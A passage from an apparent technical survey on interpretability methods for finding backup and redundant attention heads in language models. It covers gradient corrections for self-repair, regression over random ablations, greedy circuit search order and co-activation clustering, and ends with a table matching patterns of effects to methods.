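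The number of gates found of each type is less reliable. On the same model, a greedy search returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while methods that learn which connections to keep returned far more ADDER connections. The method also fails in the earlier example of a behaviour that needs any two of three heads.

### Gradients corrected for self-repair

Gradient methods need the least computation, since one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every head. Self-repair distorts these estimates, because a head's gradient reflects only what remains of its contribution after later layers cancel part of it.

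AtP*, a 2024 method by Kramár and colleagues, corrects for this with GradDrop, which repeats the calculation once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through what that layer adds, and combines the results. When GradDrop blocks the layer that does the cancelling, the result reflects the head's full contribution. GIM, a 2025 method by Edin and colleagues, instead changes backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, to account for interactions.

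GradDrop helps with heads whose contribution is hidden by compensation, but a dormant backup has almost no gradient for it to correct. On the IOI backups, it raised the ROC-AUC only from 0.650 to 0.665. Taking the difference between gradient scores computed before and after removing the name movers gave 0.938 with GradDrop and 0.911 without it, close to CoAx's 0.941. Most of the benefit therefore comes from comparing the two states rather than from the choice of score.

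The version without GradDrop takes two forward and two backward passes, compared with CoAx's 283 forward passes, so it suits very large models. But it measures only effects on a chosen score, such as the logit difference. In a simulation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, gradients taken after the removal found backups with an ROC-AUC of 0.95 when most of the backups' effect was on that score, but only 0.59 when little of it was. CoAx scored about 0.90 in both cases.

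### Removing many heads at random

Researchers can also remove many heads at once, in many different combinations, and use regression to estimate what each head contributes. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, did this with ten models that had to name the main object in a picture. Single ablation had told them little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit in 80% of cases. They therefore fitted

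predicted logit = b + Σ<sub>h</sub> θ<sub>h</sub>x<sub>h</sub>

where x<sub>h</sub> is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and θ<sub>h</sub> is the head's estimated contribution. The fit explained more than 77% of the variation on average in every model.

The regression can find backups that single ablation misses, but its coefficients don't reveal how heads work together. Take the two-head models from earlier, each with a score of 8, and suppose each head is intact in a random half of the runs:

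| Model | θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>2</sub> | Constant b | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4, 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Full backup | 4, 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Serial chain | 4, 4 | −2 | 67% |

The coefficients are identical in all three cases. The regression explains 67% of the variation even for a perfect backup pair, so a figure of 77% doesn't rule out substantial redundancy. Adding a term for each pair, θ<sub>12</sub>x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, would distinguish the three cases but is practical only for a short list of heads.

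The coefficient for a full backup also depends on the share of heads left intact. If each head is intact with probability p, the coefficient is 8(1 − p), which falls to 0.8 when p is 0.9. Removing half the heads makes backups easier to detect, but it would severely damage most language models. Kim and colleagues could remove many heads at once because they blocked only the information that heads take from the picture and left text processing alone.

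Kim and colleagues' best evidence of redundancy comes from comparing how many of the top heads the model needed to recover 80% of the logit with how many they had to remove before it lost 80%. The second number was much larger. If the heads' contributions simply added, the two numbers would be equal, because removing the heads that supply 80% of the logit would take away 80%. The difference suggests that other heads can compensate when the top ones are removed. The gap was wider in larger models, and Kim and colleagues conclude that these have more redundant heads. As in the earlier comparisons, though, larger models generally have more heads of every kind, which could widen the gap by itself.

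### Greedy removal and the order of the search

A greedy search for a circuit goes through the components one at a time and discards any whose removal barely changes the output. If two heads are full backups for each other, it discards whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the order of testing decides which head ends up in the circuit.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* measured this by running searches from 30 random starting points. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, greedy searches that only removed information disagreed with one another by about 22 more connections than searches that also restored it. For a method that learns which connections to keep, where the variation comes from random starting values instead of search order, the difference was about 90 connections. Even 90 is a small share of the circuit, but the connections that vary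 are the ones most likely to have substitutes.

Numerical noise alone can change the path of a search. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) pruned circuits in six versions of a model of fruit-fly vision, which isn't a language model but allows every connection to be tested. At 455 of the 615 steps, the calculation wasn't precise enough to settle the choice. Removing any single connection broke the final circuits, but smaller circuits may still exist. Ranking connections by their true individual effects didn't solve the problem either, since Dhawan typically had to keep the top 320 of the model's 604 connections to reproduce its behaviour.

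Running a greedy search in several random orders uses this weakness to test for backups. Each member of a full backup pair should survive in about half the runs, and the chance that ten runs all keep the same one is 1 in 512. With 20 interchangeable heads, each would survive in only about one run in 20, so finding them all would take many more runs.

### Groups of heads that respond together

If no heads are known to matter, a researcher can look for groups of heads that respond to the same inputs. In the tests on Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B described earlier, Xu counted a head as focused on an example if its largest attention weight was above its own median. He then used logistic regression to predict each head's state, focused or not, from the states of all the others, and used a clustering algorithm to group the heads with the strongest links. A group could count as a circuit only if ablating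 it did damage, and did more damage than ablating random groups of the same size.

All four groups from those two models passed, but a group from OLMoE-1B-7B failed. The clusters in that model matched known types of head about three standard deviations better than chance, yet ablating the chosen group improved the model's predictions. Heads can respond to the same inputs without contributing to the same behaviour, so the ablation test is essential.

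The test never compares a group's effect with that of its best single member, so a group of five heads would pass even if one of them produced the entire effect. Ablating each member alone would take only five more runs and would show whether one head accounts for the result.

Co-activation can also help to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads in GPT-2 small by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers, and got an ROC-AUC of 0.93 without removing any heads. The top of the ranking was less useful, since removing its first eight heads along with the name movers gave logit differences 1.79 away from those of the documented removal, further than removing random heads did.

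### Matching the method to the pattern

The most suitable method depends on how the single effects compare with the joint effect:

| Pattern of effects | Likely arrangement | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| One head's effect equals the joint effect, and the others are near zero | One carrier | Single ablation |
| Single effects add up to the joint effect | Shared work | Single ablation or gradients, scored in logits |
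| Each single effect is about as large as the joint effect | Serial chain | Single ablation; restoring heads one at a time misses them |
| Known heads contribute a lot directly, but removing them does little damage | Backups or weakened suppression | CoAx, or gradients before and after removal |
| Removing one head does little, but restoring one does a lot | Parallel copies | Removal and restoration combined |
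| Removing or restoring one head does little, but the joint effect is large | Fixed-rate backup, or a behaviour that needs only some of its heads | CoAx if the primary heads are known; otherwise random removal of many heads |

A researcher with no candidate group doesn't know the joint effect yet, so it is practical to start by removing and restoring every head once. At the speed reported for Llama-3.1-8B, that would take about six minutes with 48 prompts. Once there is a primary set to remove, CoAx takes about six more minutes. Greedy removal in several random orders is more useful later, for trimming a group that these searches have found.
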